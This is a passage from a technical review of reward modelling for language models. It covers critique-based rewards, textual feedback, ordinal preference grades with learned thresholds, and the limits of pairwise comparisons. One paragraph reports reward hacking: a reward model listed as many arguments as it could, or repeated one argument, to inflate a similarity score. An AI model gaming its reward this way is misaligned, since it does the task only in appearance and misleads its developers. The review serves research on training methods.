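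Better critiques may not produce a better policy, because the policy is not trained on the critiques themselves. The Alibaba team turned the reward model's choices into scores by running a tournament among the responses to each prompt, and trained a policy on those scores. Four language models compared its answers on Arena Hard v2 with those of a policy trained using the outcome-only reward model. On average, the first policy won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%, and the rest were ties. Its lead ranged from 5 to 23 points depending on the judge. It also wrote shorter responses, so a bias toward longer responses does not explain its lead.

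### Assigning criticism to parts of a response

A comment can also show where a fault is, which neither a preference nor a verdict on the whole response records. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, use this information as follows:

1. GPT-4o reasons about a response, writes a critique, and quotes the phrases that the critique praises or faults.
2. A reward model with 8 billion parameters learns to produce both the critique and the quotations.
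3. Each token (a word or part of a word) in a praised phrase gets +1, each token in a faulted phrase gets −1, and all others get 0.
4. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO, computes a separate advantage for each token and updates the policy.

PPO discounts later rewards. With a typical discount of 0.95 per token, a reward at the end of a response has only 36% of its strength for a token 20 positions earlier, while a reward placed on the faulty token applies there at full strength.

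The policy still receives a three-way verdict, but on tokens instead of whole responses. In the medicine example, the wrong dose might take up three tokens and the repeated paragraph fifty. If the reward model quoted both in full, the repetition would receive a far larger total penalty. Omissions are even harder to handle, because a missing warning has no tokens to penalise. In one of the researchers' examples, the critique is that a summary leaves out a worry that a manuscript may be rejected, but the phrases marked as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor".

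The researchers tested the method on three tasks. ROUGE-L measures overlap with a human-written summary, the code score is the average share of problems solved on the first attempt, and AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare answers with those of a reference model.

| Test | PPO with one score per response | Text2Grad without written reasoning | Text2Grad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (ROUGE-L) | 0.262 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
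| Code (four benchmarks) | 62.5 | 59.2 | 66.1 |
| General questions (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 32.4 | 28.6 | 34.7 |

Text2Grad learned from GPT-4o's critiques, while the PPO baseline's reward model was trained on preference pairs or, for code, on which programs passed their tests. Text2Grad's gains over PPO could therefore come from GPT-4o's knowledge as much as from the location of the rewards. The toxicity experiment by Wu and colleagues varied only the location, so it is better evidence about the effect of location.

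In the middle column, GPT-4o marked phrases without first writing an explanation. The resulting policy did worse on code than the model before training, which scored 61.1. Rewarding parts of a response therefore works only if the labels are accurate, and writing an explanation first seems to help GPT-4o choose them. Labelling individual tokens instead of phrases lowered ROUGE-L to 0.196, about the same as before reinforcement learning. These labels covered about 70% of the tokens, including many function words that indicate little about quality.

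The reward model was much better at finding faults in code than in general answers. For code, GPT-4o had also faulted 84% of the tokens that the reward model marked as bad. For general questions the figure was 46%, and the reward model found only 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o had faulted. A programming error is usually in a specific part of the code, while what makes an answer vague or unhelpful may not be in any one place.

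Most of this feedback came from GPT-4o, but the summary dataset also includes comments from people. Training on the human comments gave a ROUGE-L of 0.286, almost the same as the 0.291 from training on GPT-4o's critiques.

### Using feedback as an instruction

An earlier method gives the policy the feedback itself instead of a reward. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) introduced ALT, which trains a policy to predict a response from the prompt and the feedback on that response. Bad responses are useful too, as examples of what gets bad feedback. After training, the user puts the desired feedback, such as "nontoxic", in front of the prompt.

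One version of ALT converted numerical feedback into words. The researchers scored responses with a toxicity classifier and sorted them into five groups, labeled from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". An earlier method, Quark, had labeled its five groups with new symbols that had no prior meaning. The highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of each prompt averaged 0.148 for Quark and 0.082 for ALT. Both methods used five labels, so more detailed feedback cannot explain the difference. ALT probably did better because the policy had already learned what "toxic" meant.

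When ALT trained a policy on GPT-3.5's unrestricted comments on summaries, the policy was no better than the model it started from. GPT-3.5 sometimes contradicted itself about the same summary. It was more consistent when it chose among four set phrases, and ALT did improve dialogue responses with those. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists ALT among the methods that preserve the full critique, but ALT's successful versions used only four or five phrases.

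*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares training on free-text comments with training on scores. GPT-5 nano commented on each response and scored it. One policy learned from the comments, much as in ALT, and others learned from the scores with GRPO. On mathematics, average accuracy was 38.7% with comments and 38.4% with scores. On general reasoning, it was 47.8% with comments and 47.5% with the best score-based method.

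Of these experiments, this one comes closest to directly measuring how much is lost by reducing feedback to a score, and it found almost no loss. However, the training algorithms differed, and the tasks were well suited to scores. When a question has a correct answer, one number can express most of what matters about a response. This is less true when a response is clear but also repetitive and dangerous. Tayal and colleagues also consider it unclear when verbal feedback improves a policy or lets it learn from fewer examples.

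### The cost of text and the need for a verdict

Paying people to write comments is the main expense, and Abadal Lloret and colleagues acknowledge that text may be harder to collect than comparisons. Processing the text is cheaper. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, each training step took 26% longer for the 7-billion-parameter model and 17% longer for a 32-billion-parameter one, and there were also fees for GPT-5 mini. Text2Grad added 9% to 11% per step, and GPT-4o's annotations for all three datasets cost about $73.

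Training on text still requires deciding which responses are good. Luo and colleagues used GPT-5 nano's scores to choose the positive comments that guided their policy. They also had to remove comments about length, because asking for concise answers made the responses shorter in each round and destabilised training.

The Alibaba team used the preference to check the critique. When they gave the bonus even for wrong choices, average accuracy fell from 63.4% to 62.8%. The similarity score was also open to reward hacking. When the team measured recall alone, the reward model listed as many arguments as it could. With F1, it repeated the same argument in long runs.

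Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, combine the two kinds of signal more directly. Their policy answers a prompt, reads a critique, and writes a revision. Training then makes good revisions more probable as first answers, so that the policy no longer needs the critique. The critique helps to produce a better response, but a numerical reward still determines whether the revision was an improvement:

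advantage = reward of the revision − average reward of the first answers

Comparing revisions with first answers avoids a common tie. If each revision has a 90% chance of being correct, all eight in a group will be correct 43% of the time. Those eight would tie if they were compared only with one another, even if most of the first answers were wrong. In tests on puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing, this method outperformed GRPO without text feedback.

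## Ordered ratings and the thresholds between them

Written comments take a lot of time, and a grade is a quicker way to add information to a comparison. The annotator picks the better response and also records how much better it is. If two sets of medicine instructions differ only in that one repeats a paragraph, an annotator might call the other "slightly better". If one instead gives the wrong dose, the other is "significantly better". A plain comparison would record the same label in both cases.

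For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected four grades of preference, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better or unsure". Annotators for the HelpSteer datasets had three grades in each direction, coded from −3 to 3. These grades are ordered, but the step from "slightly better" to "better" may not be as large as the step from "better" to "much better". Annotators may also draw the lines between grades in different places, which is the calibration problem that led *RLBFF* to use yes-or-no verdicts. A developer who wants to train on grades has to choose numerical values for them or learn the values from the data.

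### Earlier ways of using the grades

The simplest option is to discard the grades and record only which response was chosen and which was rejected. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this is still the most common practice. Meta went further in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It again collected four grades, but merged "significantly better" with "better" and discarded the pairs with the two weaker grades. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024), Liu, Pan and colleagues object that discarding those pairs wastes labels Meta had already paid for, and that merging the top two grades loses information.

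One reason to discard weak preferences is that their labels may be mostly noise. The *Llama 2* reward model for helpfulness agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs but only 54.7% of the "negligibly better" ones, where chance would give 50%. But *Llama 2* also shows the share of these weak pairs growing from batch to batch as the policy improved, so a developer who discards them loses a larger share of the data each round.

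Three other methods keep the grade and put it into the Bradley-Terry loss. If Δ is the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one, the ordinary loss is −log sigmoid(Δ).

- **Margin loss**, from *Llama 2*: −log sigmoid(Δ − m). The margin m is larger for stronger preferences, for example 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four grades.
- **Scaled loss**, from *HelpSteer2-Preference*: −m × log sigmoid(Δ). Here m is a weight, such as 3, 2 or 1, and a strong preference counts as much as several weak ones.
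- **Soft labels**, which Apple used for its own language models: −p × log sigmoid(Δ) − (1 − p) × log sigmoid(−Δ). The grade becomes a probability p that the chosen response is really better, such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 or 0.65.

These formulas look similar but train the reward model quite differently. The next table shows how strongly each loss widens the gap between two scores (the slope of the loss) when the chosen response leads by 1 and when it leads by 3. A negative number means training narrows the gap.

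| Loss | "Slightly better", lead of 1 | "Significantly better", lead of 1 | "Slightly better", lead of 3 | "Significantly better", lead of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Margin (m = 1 or 3) | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Scaled (m = 1 or 3) | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Soft label (p = 0.75 or 0.95) | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.20 | 0.00 |

Only the soft-label loss penalizes a gap for being too wide. With p = 0.75 it is lowest at a gap of ln(0.75/0.25), about 1.1, and with p = 0.95 it is lowest at about 2.9. The other losses keep falling as the gap grows, even for a pair that the annotator considered nearly equal.

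The evidence for margins is thin. They helped the *Llama 2* reward model mainly on pairs that were easy to tell apart, and large margins gave the same average accuracy as small ones, to within 0.1 points. Margins also split the scores into a high cluster and a low cluster, and larger margins made the split stronger, so finer labels can produce rewards that look less finely graded. Meta warned that PPO may be sensitive to such changes in the reward distribution. It removed the margin for Llama 3 because the improvements diminished as the data grew.

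*HelpSteer2-Preference* compares the ordinary, margin and scaled losses on the same data with a 70-billion-parameter model. On RewardBench, an older test that counts how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, the ordinary and margin losses both reached 91.5 and the scaled loss reached 92.7. Starting from a model already trained on helpfulness ratings raised these scores to 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7, respectively. The scaled loss has the same effect as showing the model strong preferences more often, and unlike the margin loss, it doesn't require any particular gap between the two responses' scores.

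*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) used an estimated preference strength in place of annotators' grades. Adding a margin helped across the whole dataset, but by itself it helped little on the strongest preferences, because the differences were already large. Soft labels helped there by keeping the training loss from falling too fast, and combining them with a margin worked best.

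All three methods depend on numbers that somebody made up. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses weights of 10, 3 and 1, where Wang and colleagues used 3, 2 and 1. It calls its loss a margin loss, but the formula is the scaled one. Soft labels can have a firmer basis. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), p estimates the true probability of a preference, for example from the share of raters who chose a response. If seven out of ten raters pick A, p is 0.7. But a developer who decides that "slightly better" means 0.75 is choosing a number without counting raters' choices.

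### Learning where each grade begins

Ordinal regression is a standard statistical tool for ordered categories. It assumes a continuous scale under the grades and estimates the thresholds where one grade ends and the next begins. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues apply it to reward models. A pair's position on the scale is the difference between its two rewards, and the thresholds are extra parameters trained along with the reward model.

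Seven grades need six thresholds. Let Δ now be the reward of response A minus that of response B, with positive grades favouring A. The probability of a grade is then:

P(grade) = sigmoid(upper threshold − Δ) − sigmoid(lower threshold − Δ)

The lowest grade has no lower threshold, so its second term is 0, and the highest has no upper one, so its first term is 1. Suppose the thresholds are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and A leads by 1.0:

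| Grade | Range on the scale | Probability of this grade or a lower one | Probability of this grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | below −3 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| −2 | −3 to −1.5 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| −1 | −1.5 to −0.5 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| +1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| +2 | 1.5 to 3 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| +3 | above 3 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

The lead of 1.0 is in the middle of the range for +1, but +2 is slightly more probable because its range is wider. Afsharrad and colleagues describe two ways to predict a grade, by finding the range that contains the difference or by taking the most probable grade, and treat them as equivalent. In this example, the first method gives +1 and the second gives +2.

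The main loss is the negative log-likelihood, −log P(observed grade). It is 1.35 if the annotator chose +2 and 4.02 if the annotator chose −3. Training can reduce the loss by moving the rewards or the thresholds. For example, if annotators choose +3 more often than the model predicts, the top threshold tends to move down.

Like soft labels, this loss can narrow a gap as well as widen it. For a pair with grade +1, the slope is zero at a difference of 1.0. At a difference of 3 it is −0.74, a much stronger correction than the soft label's −0.20.

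For the top grade, the likelihood loss is −log sigmoid(Δ − 3), which is exactly the margin loss with a margin of 3. For lower grades, the margin loss treats each label as "at least this much better" and drops the upper limit. The margin loss is therefore closer to having a model of how people assign grades than Afsharrad and colleagues suggest when they criticise the older losses for lacking one. It still lacks the upper limit and a way to learn the margins from data.

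The order of the two responses is arbitrary, so the thresholds for preferring A should mirror those for preferring B. This symmetry leaves three thresholds to learn instead of six. Afsharrad and colleagues also tested a version with six free thresholds, as well as another loss that adds a penalty for each threshold on the wrong side of the difference. The symmetric likelihood version did best overall.

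### Why the thresholds grow without a penalty

Learning rewards and thresholds together creates a new problem. Take a pair with grade +1, a difference of 1.0 and a range from 0.5 to 1.5, and multiply everything by the same number:

| Multiplier | Difference | Range for +1 | Probability of +1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.24 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 to 3 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 to 15 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

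The loss has almost vanished because the model's predictions have become more confident, though the model has learned nothing new about the pair. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair lies inside its correct range, a larger multiplier on the rewards and thresholds always lowers the total loss. No finite set of rewards and thresholds is then optimal, and training can enlarge both indefinitely.

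Real annotators contradict one another, so some pairs will usually be in the wrong range. The loss on those pairs grows in proportion to the multiplier, which should eventually stop the thresholds and rewards from growing. But when the researchers trained without a penalty, both kept growing through the whole run.

To fix this, the researchers add λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. This penalizes large thresholds, and because the rewards have to fit between the thresholds, it keeps the rewards small too. With λ = 1 the thresholds settled early in training, while with λ = 0.1 they alternated between stable periods and sudden jumps, and the researchers avoided using checkpoints from the jumps. The best values of λ were between 0.1 and 5 and depended on the model and dataset. Developers no longer have to make up margins or weights, but they do have to tune λ.

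### How well the thresholds work

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on two datasets, and scored them on two benchmarks, which gives twelve average scores for each method. The table compares the symmetric likelihood loss with the best older loss in each setting.

| Base model and data | RM-Bench, thresholds | RM-Bench, best older loss | RewardBench, thresholds | RewardBench, best older loss |
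|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 65.1 | 65.7 (margin) | 84.3 | 80.2 (margin) |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 64.7 | 63.0 (scaled) | 77.9 | 80.0 (scaled) |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer2 | 63.7 | 62.7 (soft label) | 76.8 | 80.7 (soft label) |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 67.6 | 67.3 (scaled) | 80.7 | 80.5 (soft label) |
| Mistral, HelpSteer3 | 60.1 | 62.0 (margin) | 74.9 | 75.6 (scaled) |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer3 | 61.5 | 60.9 (margin) | 76.4 | 73.0 (scaled) |

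An older loss scored highest of all the methods in four of the twelve settings, three with Mistral and one with Zephyr. (In the first row, the version that penalises every misplaced threshold beat the margin loss on RM-Bench by 0.1 points.) However, the best older loss varied from row to row, and a developer has to choose one in advance. Averaged over all twelve settings, the symmetric thresholds scored 71.1, the scaled loss 69.4, the margin loss 69.1 and soft labels 66.8, which is a fair but modest argument for learned thresholds.

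The researchers used a single random seed, so it is hard to know which of these gaps are real. In their noise experiment, the RewardBench average was 80.8 when they slightly corrupted 75% of the labels and 84.6 when they corrupted all of them in the same way. More corruption should not help, so differences of three or four points may be due to chance.

On RewardBench, a Llama reward model trained with thresholds ranked 282 pairs incorrectly, compared with 433 for one trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Its mistakes were also smaller. In the pairs it got wrong, it scored the worse response higher by 0.501 on average, while the Bradley-Terry model did so by 3.827 on average and sometimes by as much as 20. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the threshold model's remaining errors are mostly on ambiguous pairs, and that such a reward would be safer for training a policy.

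The difference in error size is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two models don't share a scale. The penalty keeps the threshold model's rewards small, which keeps its errors small too. The baseline had no penalty to stop its rewards from growing, and the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss falls when all the rewards grow. A fairer measure would divide the size of each model's errors by its typical gap on correctly ranked pairs. GRPO would remove much of the difference anyway, since it divides by each group's standard deviation.

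Long training may also have hurt the baseline. The main experiments ran for eight passes over the data, while Meta trained the *Llama 2* reward models for only one pass because longer training could overfit. However, the main experiments used checkpoints chosen by validation accuracy, which should limit any harm.

The count of 282 errors does not fit the main results, where the threshold model's scores by category imply close to 400 errors or more, so it may come from a different run. The comparison also leaves out the margin, scaled and soft-label losses, so it shows the value of using grades more than the value of learning thresholds. RewardBench also has known flaws. Wang and colleagues point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that the right and wrong answers to the benchmark's mathematics questions are formatted differently, which a reward model can exploit.

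Thresholds also let a reward model predict the grade itself. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and was within one grade 72.5% of the time. The best model trained with an older loss, with thresholds fitted afterwards, reached 16.1% for exact grades and 48.7% for within one grade.

Those baselines do worse than always guessing 0. About 22% of the HelpSteer2 pairs have a grade of 0 and another 33% have a grade of +1 or −1, so that rule would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one grade about 55% of the time. The baselines probably do badly because the researchers fitted the thresholds on the pairs that the reward models had trained on, where the gaps are wider than on new pairs. The margin model, for instance, was within one grade on 77.8% of its training pairs. Thresholds fitted on fresh data might have done much better. The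 jointly trained model still has a clear but not huge advantage over always guessing 0.

In the last test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved every label up or down one grade with equal chance. The RewardBench average was 84.6, compared with 84.3 for clean labels. They call this systematic noise and credit the thresholds with absorbing it. But random moves in both directions mostly cancel out, and a one-grade move never reverses a preference, although it can create or break a tie. A reward model trained only on the direction of the preference might have scored just as well, but they did not test one. An annotator who always exaggerates would be a better example of systematic error. Random grades can reverse a preference, and replacing a quarter of the labels with them lowered the average to 80.4, while replacing half lowered it to 75.7.

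They did not train a policy on any of these reward models, so it remains unknown whether better predictions of human grades lead to better responses.

### When finer labels should help

Liu and colleagues ask why extra grades should improve a reward model. They assign each grade a number from 0 to 1. With three options, for example, "worse" is 0, "same" is 0.5 and "better" is 1. They then train the model on these numbers with the soft-label loss.

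Their argument rests on one assumption. Let p be the share of the whole population that would prefer response A to response B. A label is unbiased if its average over annotators equals p:

E[label] = p

Individual labels can be far off, as long as their errors cancel. Liu and colleagues compare this to a competition Francis Galton described in 1907, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

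Suppose p is 0.8. With only 0 and 1 available, 80% of the labels must be 1. If annotators can also choose 0.5, they can reach the same average with 60% at 1 and 40% at 0.5. When annotators use only the two levels on either side of p, the variance of the labels is (upper level − p) × (p − lower level):

| Available levels | Labels used when p = 0.8 | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 80% at 1, 20% at 0 | 0.16 |
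| 0, 0.5, 1 | 60% at 1, 40% at 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 20% at 1, 80% at 0.75 | 0.01 |

All three sets of labels average 0.8, but the sets with more options have lower variance. This reduction depends on annotators using the middle options. If they ignored "same" and chose only 0 or 1, the variance would stay at 0.16 no matter how many options the form had.

The proof turns this intuition into a statement about learning, in three steps:

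1. The soft-label loss is linear in the label. Any two sets of unbiased labels therefore have the same expected loss, and with unlimited data they would lead to the same reward model.
2. A developer can always turn a fine label into a yes-or-no label by tossing a weighted coin. A label of 0.75 becomes 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. The yes-or-no label is thus the fine label with random noise added.
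3. This noise can only raise the Rademacher complexity, or leave it unchanged. Rademacher complexity measures how easily a class of models can fit random patterns, and it limits how far performance on new data can fall below performance on the training data.

When data is limited, the theorem's guarantee for finer labels is at least as good as its guarantee for coarser ones. A particular reward model may still not improve, and the theorem doesn't cover biased labels.

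To test the theory, Liu and colleagues trained two small models, with about 1 and 2 billion parameters, on four versions of the same preference data. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over five runs:

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| exact probability | 81.9 | 87.0 |
| five levels | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| three levels | 80.2 | 85.8 |
| two levels | 76.7 | 82.4 |

Most of the gain came from the third level, which added about 3.5 points for both models. Going from three levels to five added 0.8 points for one model and almost nothing for the other. On new pairs from the training dataset, all four versions were within half a point of each other. With a hinge loss instead, the third level added only 0.4 points on RewardBench.

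The grades in this experiment came from a reward model with 27 billion parameters, not from people. The model scored both responses, and the researchers converted the difference into a probability, which stood in for p. They then drew each label at random from the two nearest of five levels (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, rather than quarters), so the labels were unbiased by construction. The experiment shows that finer labels help when labels are unbiased, but it can't show whether people's labels are.

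The conversion also determined how badly the two-level labels would do. The large model's probabilities were nearly all close to 1, so the researchers divided its score differences by 20/3 before converting them. This turns a 10-point lead into a probability of 0.82 instead of more than 0.9999. A random yes-or-no label is wrong 18% of the time at the first probability and almost never at the second. The researchers chose the divisor partly because many pairs in human datasets have only weak preferences. In doing so, they treated a weak preference as a sign that people disagree, which is itself part of the assumption.

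A second experiment varied the share of ties but kept the number of training pairs at 32,768. With a quarter of the pairs tied, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2 to 84.9 for Gemma and stayed level for Llama. Higher shares had mixed effects, and training on ties alone made both models useless. A reward model can fit a dataset of only ties by giving every response the same score.

### Whether real labels are unbiased

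Strength of preference and agreement between people are different things. Suppose two sets of medicine instructions are identical except for one typo. Nearly everyone would prefer the clean version, so p is close to 1. Nearly everyone would also call it only "slightly better". If "slightly better" counts as 0.75, the labels average about 0.75, and collecting more of them won't bring the average closer to 1.

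Liu and colleagues propose fixing this in the annotators' instructions by defining "slightly better" to mean that 75% of the population would prefer the response. This gives the grade a clear numerical meaning, but annotators would have to predict other people's choices instead of giving their own judgment. For example, a specialist who notices a wrong dose that most readers would miss would have to discount the error. The HelpSteer instructions define the grades only in words.

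Groups of annotators may also use the same words differently. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the grades for general, science and coding prompts cluster around −2 and +2, while those for multilingual prompts cluster around 0. Different companies managed the two groups of annotators, and Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI, which managed the first group, may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments. If so, no single conversion from grades to numbers could be unbiased for both groups. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from an older collection. Neither explanation fits all the data, because Scale AI's annotators also graded *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where the grades cluster around 0, and the coding prompts came from the same older collection as the multilingual ones.

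The clearest departure from the assumption comes after annotation, when Wang and colleagues average only the three closest grades for each pair. If five annotators give +1, +1, +1, −2 and −2, the pair enters the dataset as a unanimous +1, although 40% of the annotators preferred the other response, and more strongly. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, this step, together with the removal of pairs that had large disagreements or an average near 0, raised the agreement score from 0.489 to 0.878. The remaining labels are more consistent, but they overstate how much people agree, which is what p is supposed to measure.

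Ordinal regression learns the thresholds between grades from the labels, so the grades' numerical values don't have to be right. If all annotators are reluctant to choose the top grade, the top threshold can move up to match. But Afsharrad and colleagues fitted one set of thresholds to each dataset, and a single set can't represent both a strict group and a lenient group. A natural next step would be to fit separate thresholds for each company, or for each annotator with enough labels, which would require the individual grades from before the filtering.

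## What comparisons and forced choices leave out

Collecting more labels reduces random error, but it can't recover information that annotators had no way to record. Picking the better of two responses doesn't show how much better it is, and having to choose a single verdict doesn't show whether the annotator found another equally defensible.

### Many weak preferences against a few strong ones

Suppose ten users ask for the medicine instructions. Response A is short. Response B is longer because it warns against combining the medicine with a common blood thinner. Seven users don't take the blood thinner and slightly prefer the shorter response, while the other three need the warning. The benefit to each user, or utility, is on a scale from 0 to 1:

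| Users | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| each of the seven | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| each of the three | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| average of all ten | 0.45 | 0.62 |

If each user picks the response that is better for them, A wins 70% of the comparisons. A Bradley-Terry reward model then scores A higher by 0.85, and the policy learns to leave out the warning. Asking another ten thousand users like these would only make the 70% estimate more precise. Grades such as "slightly better" would recover part of the difference if annotators used them consistently.

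Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this kind of loss with distortion, a ratio from voting theory. A training method's distortion is the average utility of the best possible policy divided by that of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations of users. For the ten users above, the ratio is 0.62/0.45, or about 1.4.

Real people are less consistent than these ten users. Gölz and colleagues assume that each user has their own utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model:

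P(user picks x over y) = sigmoid(β × (u(x) − u(y)))

The number β measures how reliably people pick what is better for them. If a user would pick the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, β is ln(0.99/0.01), about 4.6. Each user gives one comparison, and the number of users is unlimited, so there is no sampling error.

Inconsistency helps in the medicine example. With β at 4.6, the seven users with a slight preference pick A only 61% of the time, while the other three pick B 98% of the time. A's share of the wins falls to 44%, and the comparisons now favour the better response. As people become more reliable, this advantage disappears:

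| β | Chance of picking the worst response over the best | Comparisons won by A | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 46% | 1.08 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 44% | 2.34 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 51% | 5.0 |
| 20 | almost 0 | 62% | 10.0 |
| unlimited | 0 | 70% | no finite value |

The last column comes from a formula that Gölz and colleagues prove for cases with many possible responses:

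lowest distortion = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

A distortion of 2.34 means that users may get only 43% of the average utility that the best policy would give them. Gölz and colleagues consider this quite reasonable for a worst case.

The proof uses a population on which every method fails. For example, with β at 4.6, suppose 19% of users get a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from every other response. The remaining 81% get 0 from the special response and 0.1 from every other. The smaller group's preference is ten times as strong, but because the sigmoid flattens out, their choice probabilities are only about four times as far from 50% (99% against 61%). This offsets the difference in group size, so every pair of responses splits 50–50. The data would be identical whichever response was the special one, so a method can only guess. The special response has an average utility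 of 0.19, and every other response has 0.08.

The ratio is large here, but the loss is only about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratio reaches 2.34 only as the larger group's utilities shrink towards zero, and then even the best response helps very few people.

### Standard preference training and the best possible method

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in head-to-head comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that it reaches the lowest possible distortion, which RLHF does not reach.

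Given unlimited data and complete freedom to set scores, a Bradley-Terry reward model combines conflicting comparisons by ranking responses by the share of comparisons they win against randomly drawn opponents. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this is the same ranking as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. When β is large, the distortion of RLHF without a KL term is at least about β, which is twice the best possible value. This distortion never exceeds the square of the best possible value, and that square is 5.5 when β is 4.6.

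With a limit on how far the policy may move from its starting model, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. A construction with three responses shows why. Here it is with numbers for β = 4.6:

| Users | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| 4% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| average | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Response c usually beats both a and b. But b wins 4.9% of its comparisons with c, because 4% of users love b, while a wins only 4.6%. If c appears in the data several hundred times as often as a or b, the reward model scores b above a, even though users would pick a over b 70% of the time. If the starting model also almost never writes c, the policy can't move far enough from that model to write c often, so it learns to write b rather than a.

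This failure occurs only when the responses that people compared differ greatly from those the policy can write. Developers often avoid this by sampling the pairs from the model they are training. Gölz and colleagues leave open how far RLHF's distortion can rise above the lower limit of about β in that case.

Typical losses may also be much smaller than worst-case ones. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, and kept other ratings to measure utility. They divided people into groups and found that distortion for the group that did worst averaged 1.28 with Nash learning, which gives everyone the same mix of coffees, and 1.08 with a method that gives different groups different mixes. Four coffees are a much easier case than open-ended text, but the experiment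 suggests that part of the loss comes from giving everyone the same mix.

### Tradeoffs between prompts

Utility can be lost even when people agree. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) assume that everyone shares the same utilities and that the data is perfect. Their annotator never makes a mistake and will compare any two responses to any prompt, as often as the developer wants.

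They describe a pretrained model as a set of ready-made strategies. Training after that teaches the model which strategy to use on which prompt, but the model can't tell all prompts apart, so it must use the same strategy on many of them. The prompts then play the part of voters, and the strategies are the candidates. Their example has three prompts and three strategies, and numbers chosen to fit it might be:

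| | Answer directly | Answer and double-check | Look for a trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| prompt 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| prompt 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| prompt 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| average utility | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| comparisons won, out of six | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Double-checking is not the best strategy on any single prompt, but it has the highest average value. RLHF would train the model to answer directly, because that wins the most comparisons. A better algorithm could not reliably fix this from the comparisons alone. If double-checking were worth 0.1 on prompt 3 instead of 0.8, every comparison would come out the same, but answering directly would have the highest average.

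Zhao and colleagues prove that this problem exists for every pretrained model and every algorithm that learns only from comparisons. In each case, some set of utilities makes the best achievable policy better than the one the algorithm learns, by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies. Nobody can count the strategies in a real language model, so the theorem does not predict how much a particular model would lose.

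Zhao and colleagues are concerned with research reports, trip planning and creative writing. Success in these tasks comes in degrees and no program can check it, so people have to judge the results. Zhao and colleagues conclude that more comparisons will not be enough for such tasks, and that people will need to give some scores.

They also tested whether comparisons discourage backtracking, a useful habit in which a model stops to reconsider an earlier step. For each of 50 reasoning questions, they took two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. This fits the theory, but when both answers are correct, the shorter one is a sensible choice. A real dataset would also include pairs in which only the answer with backtracking was correct, where backtracking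 helps most, and that answer would be preferred.

### When noisy comparisons reveal strength

A good reply to these results is that if people make more mistakes when two responses are close, the rate of mistakes shows how close the responses are. Zhao and colleagues assumed an annotator who makes no mistakes, which removes this information. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that if people with identical utilities compared each pair many times, their choices would reveal those utilities up to a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The distortion would then be 1, meaning no loss.

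This reply depends on several assumptions:

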